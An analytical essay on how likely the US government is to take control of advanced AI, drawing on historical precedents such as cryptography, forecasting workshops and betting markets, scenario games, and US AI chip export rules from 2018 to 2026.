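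The US government had stronger legal tools against encryption products. Export law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed permission to sell it abroad. The NSA also lobbied covertly for weaker technical standards. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held copies of the keys. Adoption was voluntary, and almost no companies used the chip.

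In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, which soon spread abroad over the internet despite US export rules. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish encryption code, and judges agreed that code could be protected speech. In 2000 the government relaxed most of the export rules.

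The argument came back in 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the demand after finding another way to unlock the phone. Leung concluded that companies had apparently won both disputes, over exports and over compulsory access to encrypted data.

Consumer brands such as Apple and Google publicly refused to cooperate with the US government, but less visible service providers handed user data to the NSA. A government that cannot win a legal fight with the most famous companies may still get much of what it wants from others.

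The history of cryptography partly supports the prediction about AI, but it also suggests that government control may be hard to maintain. The US government treated cryptography as a security matter from the beginning and spent about 25 years trying to restrict it, as the security and closing claims would lead us to expect. But it couldn't make the restrictions last. An encryption method is a few pages of mathematics that any computer can run, so in this respect it resembles AI research and model weights more than chips.

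The research organization RAND likewise treated physical and non-physical assets as separate problems for governments. It compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and found that none was a perfect analogue.

By the late 1990s, customers could also get strong encryption from other countries or as free software, so the American rules mainly hurt American sellers. Controls on AI have a similar weakness. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, most of the leading reasoning models with openly available weights came from Chinese institutions as of early 2026, and American licensing cannot stop those from spreading.

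### Counting innovations

A few detailed cases can show how a government might behave, but estimating how often it behaves that way requires counting cases. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of innovations since the 1880s that might resemble advanced AI. It includes technologies with uses across the economy, ambitious goals that a serious scientific field pursued and achieved, and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Another researcher then used a slightly modified version of the list to estimate how often the US government controls such innovations.

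The researcher counted a government as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. A joint project with a company could qualify, but ordinary regulation could not. This measure most closely matches the ownership claim. It is irrelevant to the closing claim, because a government could ban every export of a technology and still not count as in control.

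The government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 innovations on the list, or 28%. The counts include fractions partly because several parties sometimes shared control.

| Group | Innovations | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Other years | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Cost over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
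| Lower cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Because advanced AI is expensive to build, the researcher suggested counting each costly case three times, which raises the overall figure to 31%. The figure was 30% for a scenario with ten years of cold war between the United States and China, and 20% for a peaceful one. The researcher called all these figures exploratory and warned against using them as forecasts, although participants in a forecasting workshop drew on data of this kind.

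One reader objected that the researcher had applied the idea of government control poorly. The airplane scored zero, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War. Decoding the human genome also scored zero, although the US government started and directed the Human Genome Project and provided much of its funding. The researcher replied that Anderson-Samways had supplied most of the scores and had counted the Wright brothers, who were not working for the government, as the inventors of the airplane. The researcher considered the scores approximate but reasonable on average.

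The reader answered that, by this logic, AI is already permanently a private technology, because Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Frank Rosenblatt invented neural networks with little government involvement. That example is disputable, since the US Navy paid for Rosenblatt's work.

The disagreement noticeably affects the government's share. If the genome's score changes from 0 to 1, the government controls 8.7 of the 27.5 innovations, and its share rises from 28% to 32%. If the airplane's score changes too, the share rises to 35%.

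The effect on the comparison between war and peace is larger. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 and scientists finished decoding the genome in 2003, so both cases belong to the peacetime group. Changing their scores raises that group's share from 19% to 36%, slightly above the wartime figure of 35%. The gap between war and peace, the most interesting finding in the data, therefore depends on two judgment calls.

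The reader's case is stronger for the genome than for the airplane. Even for the genome, a score of 1 is probably too high, because a British charity paid for a large part of the public project and a private company, Celera, ran a rival one. A score of 0.5 would put the overall share at 30%. The airplane companies' wartime work came decades after the invention, so it doesn't show that the government controlled the invention, but it does raise the question of which stage matters. The researcher acknowledged that the list was inconsistent, dating some technologies to a scientific breakthrough and others to the first full deployment. The choice of stage could decide the answer for AI, because a government might ignore the breakthrough and step in when a company is about to deploy the system.

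Even if every case were scored correctly, 27.5 cases would be a small sample. If the sample were random, a standard 95% confidence interval around the 28% would run from about 15% to 47%. For the costly innovations, where the count is three out of eight, it would run from about 14% to 69%. But the sample isn't random. It omits the gene-editing method CRISPR and the F-35 fighter, and it mixes broad entries such as "nanotechnology" with very specific experiments on viruses. The intervals don't account for uncertainty about which technologies belong on the list.

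The smaller case studies have the same weakness. Leung found that the state tried to restrict exports in all three cases. Even if governments did that for only half of all strategic technologies, there would be a one-in-eight chance of finding it in all three of three randomly chosen cases.

A few cases can refute a general rule much more easily than they can establish one. Cryptography alone shows that a determined state can fail to restrict a technology, and Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons shows that a state may give up a weapon it could have kept.

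*AI-Relevant Regulatory Precedents* uses a more careful method of choosing cases. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, searched every US federal agency for precedents relevant to regulating advanced AI and scored the agencies on five variables. The results included the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Reserve (which supervises banks), and the office that licenses commercial space launches. These agencies have extensive powers over private companies without owning them. The search was bound to find regulators because it was looking for them, but people who take their examples only from weapons programs can easily overlook regulation without ownership.

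### Is private AI a break with the past?

Two recent papers draw nearly opposite lessons from this history. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, wrote that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, was being developed without state involvement. Six months later, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* grouped AI with those technologies. It argues that every civilian technology with military uses that substantially changed the power of states has come under government authority in its national security applications.

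The two claims are compatible. Hastings-Woodhouse was describing who builds the technology, which in 2025 was private companies with very little government oversight. The 2026 paper is about who decides how armies and intelligence agencies use it.

Limiting the 2026 claim to military uses makes it easier to defend but much less informative. A government buys whatever its army uses, so it will nearly always have authority over those uses. The paper counts cryptography among its examples, though it concedes that the technology spread beyond the reach of regulation. If the rule still holds when a state fails to control civilian use, it can't be used to predict whether governments will control what AI companies build for everyone else. The paper also describes cryptography as commercially developed, whereas Leung traces its origins to secret work inside the NSA.

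The comparison with the atomic bomb is weaker still, although people who call for a new Manhattan Project for AI rely on it. The US government didn't have to take the bomb project away from anyone, because it started the project itself, during a war, when nobody else could have paid for it and there was no civilian market. AI companies can raise the money themselves. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, OpenAI raised $40 billion from investors in a single round in March 2025, more than the whole Manhattan Project cost after adjusting for inflation. The bomb is therefore no evidence that a state would seize a project from private owners who are already paying for it.

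Judged by the same four claims as AI, the American record on the main precedents looks roughly like this:

| Technology | Security | Closing | Control | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | From the start | Secrecy by law from 1946 | Complete over weapons, strict licensing of civilian power | Government built and owned the weapons program |
| Space | From the start | Export limits, tightened for satellites in 1998 | Mostly through contracts and licenses | Government ran the leading program, and companies stayed private |
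| Biotechnology | Weapons work until 1969, then mostly after 2001 | Limits on dangerous pathogens and foreign researchers | Research rules, often tied to funding | Government did not take over the industry |
| Cryptography | From the start | Attempted for decades, mostly abandoned by 2000 | Attempted, mostly without success | NSA kept its own program, and companies stayed private |

The government tried to restrict access to all four technologies. It ran the leading project only where it had started the work or was paying for most of it, and it never took over a company that already led one of these fields.

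In August 1918, during the First World War, the US government took control of the country's telephone and telegraph companies, including AT&T, and put them under the Post Office. The companies' own managers kept running the networks day to day, and the government gave the companies back a year later.

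## What forecasters and role-playing exercises predicted

Other researchers have asked people how likely the US government is to take control of advanced AI, or have run role-playing games about it. The answers range from 3% to 78%, mostly because "control" means something different in each question.

### A workshop with eleven participants

The most careful estimates come from a 2025 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy paper, *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney. It reports on a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts' previous employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and two major AI companies.

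The participants had to forecast who would build the first AIR-10, the organizers' term for an AI system that lets leading research teams develop better algorithms and new model designs ten times as fast. In principle, one could test a candidate by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI newer than 2022 and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which team was which. If nobody ran such a test, a panel of experts would decide. The organizers chose this threshold because AI that speeds up AI research might soon lead to far more powerful systems, so it's a reasonable stand-in for the start of the takeoff Bostrom wrote about.

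A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the system and acquired the finished model to use as it saw fit. If the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but never did, the project would not count, because the government wouldn't get the model. A project would also not count if a law made the company hand over a copy of any militarily important model, because the government would have had no say in the training.

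The method, called the IDEA protocol, is named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. It's a variant of the Delphi method, which also lets a panel revise its estimates after seeing one another's, but IDEA doesn't require the panel to agree at the end. The workshop went like this:

1. A professional forecaster, Peter Wildeford, trained the participants in judging how confident they should be, and the organizers cleared up questions about the definitions.
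2. Each participant privately entered forecasts and reasons in an app.
3. The organizers showed everyone's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, and participants could change their own.
4. The organizers presented data on 35 past American innovations, and participants could revise again.
5. A facilitator from RAND led a discussion of the disagreements.
6. Participants made their final forecasts, which the organizers averaged.

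For the main question, participants assumed that AIR-10 is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. Forecasters averaged 28% and policy experts averaged 40%. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of a perfectly rational and fully informed forecaster. The average range ran from 11% to 61%.

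They then divided the total among five kinds of project.

| Kind of project | What happens | Chance | Share of the 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs | 14% | 41% |
| Single contractor | One company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% | 26% |
| Government lab | One government lab does the whole job | 4% | 12% |
| Nationalized company | A private lab starts the project and a government lab finishes it | 4% | 12% |
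| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% | 9% |

Outright nationalization makes up about an eighth of the total. Adding legal compulsion brings the two most coercive options to 7%, or about a fifth. Participants also gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project if there was one. Multiplying 46% by 34% gives about a 16% chance that AIR-10 would come from a project under military or intelligence control.

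The 4% for nationalization covers only a transfer in the middle of the project. If the government took over a company before the project began, that would count as a government lab, and if it merged several companies, that would count as a consortium. Seizing the model after training would not count at all, although two participants thought a takeover was more likely at that stage, when officials could see what the system could do. The chance that the government takes over a leading AI company at some point could therefore be well above 4%.

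The full 34% is closer to a forecast that governments would own advanced AI, and it is little evidence about whether they would control it. A government could license every training run and block every dangerous release without meeting the workshop's definition.

The participants' reasons resemble the early arguments. Three cited national security, particularly if China seemed close to matching the United States. Four thought the government would rather support private companies than lead, because of pro-market principles or a lack of expertise. Four participants said AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could set up a project. One said the milestone might not grab officials' attention, which is similar to Bostrom's worry that governments would miss the breakthrough.

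The participants favored a consortium partly because they thought the government wouldn't want to pick a winner among several strong companies. Two also noted that the category was very broad, since any two labs would count. The participants ranked legal compulsion last. Five thought it would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI, but two said companies were already trying to build such a system and would not need to be forced.

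These numbers are only a rough guide. The organizers invited 26 people and 11 accepted, so one participant who changed a forecast by 33 points would move the average by three points. People who accept such an invitation may also take government projects more seriously than those who decline.

The discussion did little to bring the participants into agreement. Eight of the eleven raised their main forecast after seeing the historical data, which gave a figure of 59% with the five groups of innovations weighted equally. But the changes were fairly small on average, and according to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the first forecasts still explained about 90% of the variation in the final ones. The average range widened slightly, from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points.

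IDEA is too new to have a long track record, so its accuracy over ten years is also unknown. The organizers found only two studies suggesting that Delphi panels can forecast well over decades. A third study found some long-range skill among individual forecasters, but on subjects that change more slowly than AI policy.

### Online forecasts and betting markets

Several websites publish running forecasts on looser versions of the question. In June 2025, Metaculus, which collects predictions without betting, opened *Will the US government take control of any US AI company*. The question also covers individual AI projects and has a deadline at the end of 2028. In 2025, forecasters on an earlier Metaculus question, about who would first develop "transformative AI", gave a government project a 13% chance.

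Manifold, where users bet with play money, has a market called *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*. Its rules require the government to have "direct managerial authority", which must be dominant but need not be complete. Contracts don't count, however large. But the market's creator listed several examples that would count, though many people wouldn't call them a takeover: the government forcing OpenAI to shut down, an intelligence agency copying its technology, or credible sources reporting that officials were consistently and successfully pressuring the chief executive toward government objectives. Another Manifold market, *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies*, has the same rules.

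Kalshi, where people bet real money, has a market that pays out if the government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030 (PredictMarketCap, *Will the US government take control of any AI company*, 2026). The table shows how the four forecasts moved.

| Control of | Platform | Deadline | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any US AI company or project | Metaculus | Before 2029 | 20% in October 2025 (82 forecasters) | 23% in June 2026 |
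| OpenAI or its major technologies | Manifold | Before 2030 | 37% in November 2024 (67 traders) | 21% in February 2026 (88 traders) |
| Anthropic or its major technologies | Manifold | Before 2030 | 23% in September 2025 (14 traders) | 23% in April 2026 (23 traders) |
| Any private AI company or project | Kalshi | Before 2030 | 37% in March 2026 | 40% in June 2026 |

The OpenAI figure fell by almost half, partly because less time remained for a takeover. If the chance of a takeover were spread evenly over the years to 2030, the passage of time alone would have lowered the figure from 37% to about 30%. The rest of the fall reflects traders changing their minds, or a change in who was trading.

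The Anthropic figure is odder because the estimated chance of a government takeover was 23% in both September 2025 and April 2026, even though the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk early in 2026, which the government had never done to an American firm. The steady figure is in effect a slight rise, since the shrinking time left for a takeover would by itself have lowered it to about 20%. Traders may have reasoned that pushing a company out of government work is nearly the opposite of taking it over, or perhaps hardly anyone was trading. The OpenAI market had risen 15 points when Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay *Situational Awareness*, apparently a larger response than the Anthropic market had to the Pentagon's declaration.

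Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that bettors' forecast of Anthropic's value at its stock market listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the announcement, then returned to $550 billion a day or two later. Traders gave the designation a 28% chance of surviving.

How a question is worded matters more than any of these movements. The clearest example is Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, which in September 2025 offered separate bets on "soft" and "hard" nationalization by January 1, 2030. Hard nationalization requires the government to acquire a majority of a company's shares and votes, or to control it comprehensively, for instance by making its staff federal employees and owning all its research. Traders put the chance of at least one frontier company being nationalized at 47% for the hard version and 78% for the soft version.

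Soft nationalization requires new federal powers in only two of three areas: management, operations and finance. A license for large training runs would meet the operations test, and a permanent government liaison with broad oversight inside the company would meet the management test. Together, those measures would count as soft nationalization even if shareholders still owned the company and its executives still ran it, though many people would call that regulation. For each of the four companies named in the market, traders thought soft nationalization was about twice as likely as hard nationalization. They gave OpenAI, for example, a 49% chance of the soft version and a 21% chance of the hard one.

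The 47% is hard to take seriously, though. It came from a market with nine traders, and in the same month Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, which also had nine, stood at 23%. That market required federal "ownership or control" of a major AI laboratory, which is if anything a looser test. It covered one year less and perhaps fewer companies, but those differences hardly explain a figure half as large.

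Traders in the same market can disagree about what they are betting on. One trader asked whether forcing Anthropic into a federal project with public and private organizations would count as control. Another tentatively said it would, and the first replied that the market's answer was then yes, because such a project was likely before 2030. Part of the 23% may therefore reflect the chance of a joint national project rather than a seizure.

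Betting markets rely on traders correcting wrong prices for profit, so they work badly when there is little to win. By June 2026, according to Octagon AI (2026), traders had exchanged only 419 contracts in Kalshi's control market. Each pays at most a dollar, so the entire market amounted to about $400. The price fell nine points on April 16 and rose nine points two days later, with no news to explain either move. Anyone who bet in 2026 might also have to wait until 2030 to collect, losing the interest the money could have earned. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, which stood at 14% in April 2026, had four traders.

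Kalshi also has a market on whether the federal government will take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2026 it was near 50% for a stake by January 2029. The previous month, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed that stake with the government. Five percent of the shares would not let the government run the company, so this market is almost no evidence about control. A stake without special rights would not even partly meet the ownership claim.

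### Games and scenarios

Role-playing games can show how governments and companies might respond to one another, though they are less suited to producing probabilities. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018, players play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. In those games, races between the players tended to be destabilizing, and corporate and national interests were hard to align.

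The lessons from these games fit the early writers' argument that rivalry would draw states in, and also the objection that companies would resist. But they come from structured interviews with three senior facilitators, whose impressions from watching many games can't show how often governments would take over companies. The players also knew that the game was about an AI race, which probably made them quicker to race than real officials would be.

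RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to artificial general intelligence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they thought the technology was. Those who believed the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal processes. This is decent evidence for one step in the argument, that people favor drastic action when they see the advantage as decisive, but it doesn't show how many officials will see it that way.

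The best-known scenario is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its research and builds superintelligence. In the story, the government forms a close partnership with OpenBrain by 2027 and gains control over key decisions about training and deployment.

The story has two endings, and the government takes the most control in the one where development slows down. It centralizes computing power and merges the leading American projects under a committee of company leaders and government officials. The president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This would go far beyond the priority orders that Fischer and colleagues already thought unlikely.

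*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* describes the scenario as a variation on an OpenAI business plan, because the government closes the competitors of OpenBrain, the leading company, and lets it absorb their staff and hardware. OpenBrain's shareholders might not object to this. The early texts mostly imagined companies as reluctant targets of state control, but a company that expected the government to favor it would have a reason to lobby for that control.

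*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's co-authors, predicted strong pressure on the government to step in once AI mastered cyberwarfare. It expected the companies to end up in roughly the position of uranium miners, as private businesses that the state watches closely, and not to be nationalized in the ordinary sense. This forecast of control without ownership is fairly close to what Leung's model would suggest.

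The same team runs tabletop exercises that begin at the scenario's April 2027, because its members think the story is much less predictable after that point. They considered major government intervention unlikely before someone built an automated research engineer. Governments behave very differently from one exercise to another, and AI 2027 reports that they are sometimes "asleep at the wheel", leaving power with the leading company. Distracted officials could certainly let a company keep control of superintelligence, since even players who have come specifically to think about it sometimes do.

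Government action could also change when such AI arrives. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who studied the AI 2027 team's models in 2025, thought superhuman AI programmers would arrive later than the team expected, partly because of government intervention. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. The workshop participants had worried that fast progress would leave the government too little time to intervene. Both effects are possible, so forecasts of state control depend on forecasts of AI progress, which have kept changing. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, moved toward FutureSearch's slower timeline during 2025 and then moved back in the first quarter of 2026.

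## US export controls on AI chips, 2018 to 2026

The closing claim can be judged without forecasts. Since 2018 the US government has published a series of documents on who may obtain AI technology, and they are a good record of what it wanted to restrict, from whom, and how often it changed its policy.

### The 2018 notice

In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which required the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies that were essential to national security but not yet on its control list. That November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export rules, asked the public for suggestions. Its notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), listed 14 fields. Under AI it named eleven items, including neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation, game playing and "AI chipsets".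 Read literally, these items covered most AI research at the time.

By 2021 the AI list had led to only one minor rule, so there was little evidence yet for the closing claim. The law required officials to consider whether other countries were already developing a technology, whether controls would slow its development in the United States, and whether they would keep it from spreading. Controls on published AI methods were hard to justify on any of these grounds. The notice also kept the existing exemption for fundamental research. The one rule came in January 2020, when the bureau began requiring licenses for a narrow kind of software that uses neural networks to pick out objects in satellite and aerial images.

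### The October 2022 chip rule

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which began requiring a license to send the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. The Bureau told its officials to presume that they would refuse most applications. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese plants produce advanced chips.

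The rule covered a chip if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a computing score of 4,800 or more. The data rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. The computing score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

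Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, was then selling the A100 in large numbers. The A100's link speed of 600 gigabytes per second met one threshold exactly, and its score of 4,992 passed the other by 4%, so officials very likely chose the thresholds with this chip in mind.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a military reason for the rule, saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. Earlier rules had mostly targeted particular buyers. The bureau argued that this no longer worked, because China deliberately mixed its civilian and military industries and a seller could not tell where a chip would end up. It therefore restricted sales to the whole country. It also cited urgency as its reason for skipping the procedure in the 2018 law that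 would have let the public comment before the rule took effect.

The rule fairly clearly supports the claim that governments would treat advanced AI as a security matter, since it was a binding measure on a key input to advanced AI and the government justified it on national security grounds. But the government's reasoning was about weapons and surveillance, not superintelligence. The episode fits Leung's prediction about export controls better than Bostrom's account of governments becoming aware of a takeoff.

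"AI chipsets" turned out to be the one item of the eleven AI items in the 2018 notice that the government could control strictly. An official can read a chip's speed in the manufacturer's brochure, and the rule required companies to use the highest figure given there. Deciding when a neural network is powerful enough to need a license would be much harder. Unlike research methods, chips also come from very few places. Nvidia designs them in California, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan with machines that depend on American technology. The United States claims authority over foreign goods made with such technology.

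The rule did little to restrict people inside the United States. Its main license requirement for AI chips did not apply to "deemed exports", so a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory needed no license under it to work with the technology. Leung had expected the government to use deemed-export controls, but in 2022 it mostly did not.

### The 2023 revision and the diffusion rule

The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that failed the link-speed test. It limited their link speed to 400 gigabytes per second but did not reduce their computing speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

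The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to restrict a chip. It also added a test of computing power per square millimeter to catch smaller chips that buyers could combine. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* describes the revision as covering China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The revision also covered companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they operated. The bureau added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, and chip factories needed a license to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20. Its score of 2,368 was just below a lower threshold of 2,400 in the new rule,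 but it had fast memory and ran trained models well.

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the government issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which extended chip licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries could expect to be refused licenses. Every other country, including India, Switzerland and Israel, faced a limit equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, though companies could get more by meeting security standards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the aim was a "trusted technology ecosystem" that would keep advanced AI from foreign adversaries.

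The diffusion rule was also the first to cover model weights. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it required a license to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest models were reaching about that scale. The requirement also applied to weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. It didn't apply to published weights, so a company could have avoided it by publishing a model's weights, even though this would have made them available to US adversaries.

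This rule restricted both chips and weights, so it would have met the closing claim by itself if it had lasted. But on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The bureau said the rule required heavy paperwork and insulted friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. Withdrawing it would loosen controls on Nvidia's customers, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that on the same day the bureau warned companies that using Ascend AI chips from Huawei, a Chinese competitor of Nvidia, could violate American export law.

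According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the announcement of non-enforcement created an opening for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips through their units outside China, and nobody knows how many they bought. A year later, on May 31, 2026, the bureau issued guidance that such sales needed a license. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that this had been the rule since 2023, which would mean the government had let sellers misunderstand it for a year.

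The bureau formally completed the withdrawal in November 2026, when it deleted most of the diffusion rule, including the entry for model weights, which no company ever had to comply with. In June 2026, the government did require licenses for finished models, but through an order to a single company, Anthropic.

### The H20 and H200 sales

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell even the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and canceled orders. The administration reversed the decision in July. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip to China. President Trump, who called the H20 obsolete, said the government had first asked for 20%.

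Lawyers raised two main objections. First, the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied that clause to a charge on cargo leaving American ports, and held that the government may charge exporters only for services it provides, roughly in proportion to how much they use them. Fifteen percent of revenue is unrelated to the cost of processing a license. Second, the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging fees for license applications. A defender could reply that the companies had agreed to pay, so the money was neither a tax nor a fee. A court might never settle the question, because the companies best placed to sue were the ones that wanted the licenses.

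The deal yielded very little. Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the US government's 15 percent share would be about $7.5 million.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved customers in China, and that the government would take 25%. A rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with scores below 21,000, more than four times the threshold of 2022. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sellers had to certify that there was enough supply for American customers, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and check who would use them. Morgan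 Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that sellers had to confirm that no military-linked or blacklisted users would get access, even over the internet.

The testing condition helped with the constitutional ban on export taxes. Chips made in Taiwan now had to enter the United States before going to China, and the administration collected its 25% as a tariff when they arrived. The Constitution lets Congress tax imports, but a court could still decide that a tariff aimed at chips meant for re-export is in effect an export tax.

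| Nvidia chip | Computing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, licensed from August 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted until January 2026, then case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 1,800 | Restricted throughout |

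The H200 has the same computing score as the H800 and a faster link. The government had banned the H800 in 2023 as too powerful. In late November 2026, Nash (2026) reported in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that documents showed the administration had approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies.

### Does selling licenses fit a security motive?

On one view, allowing H20 sales to China in return for a share of the price is inconsistent with treating the chip as a security risk. The chip is just as useful to a Chinese weapons designer whether or not the US Treasury gets a share, so if it was dangerous in April 2025, a payment did not make it safe by August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which suggests that the government would give up a security control to get something else it wanted. Scissors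 and Wong (2026) argued in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while it knowingly protects loopholes for China.

The other view is that selling older chips is good security policy. Nvidia and several of Trump's advisers argued that a complete ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei, whose profits would pay for better Chinese chips. They also argued that Chinese developers who kept using Nvidia's chips and software would stay dependent on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Beijing's efforts to keep companies from buying the H20 are some evidence that Chinese officials feared this dependence. The administration still didn't allow the sale of Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell series.

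This second argument may justify the sales, but not the payments. If the aim is to keep Chinese companies from switching to Huawei, adding 25% to the cost of American chips works against it unless Nvidia absorbs the whole amount. The revenue share makes most sense as a way to raise money, or as what a president who likes visible deals charged for permission.

The H20 and H200 sales are good evidence against Dafoe's forecast that security would likely dominate economic considerations. The weaker claim that security would heavily shape economic considerations still holds, because even the most commercially minded administration so far refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China.

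### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

Chinese companies that could not buy Blackwell chips could still rent them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The operator of a data center in Malaysia could therefore fill it with American chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing.

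The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). On November 16, 2026, the administration issued a rule that took effect three days later. Under the rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among them.

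Data centers already serving such customers had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. This restored part of the diffusion rule's worldwide reach for countries where officials feared chips would be diverted.

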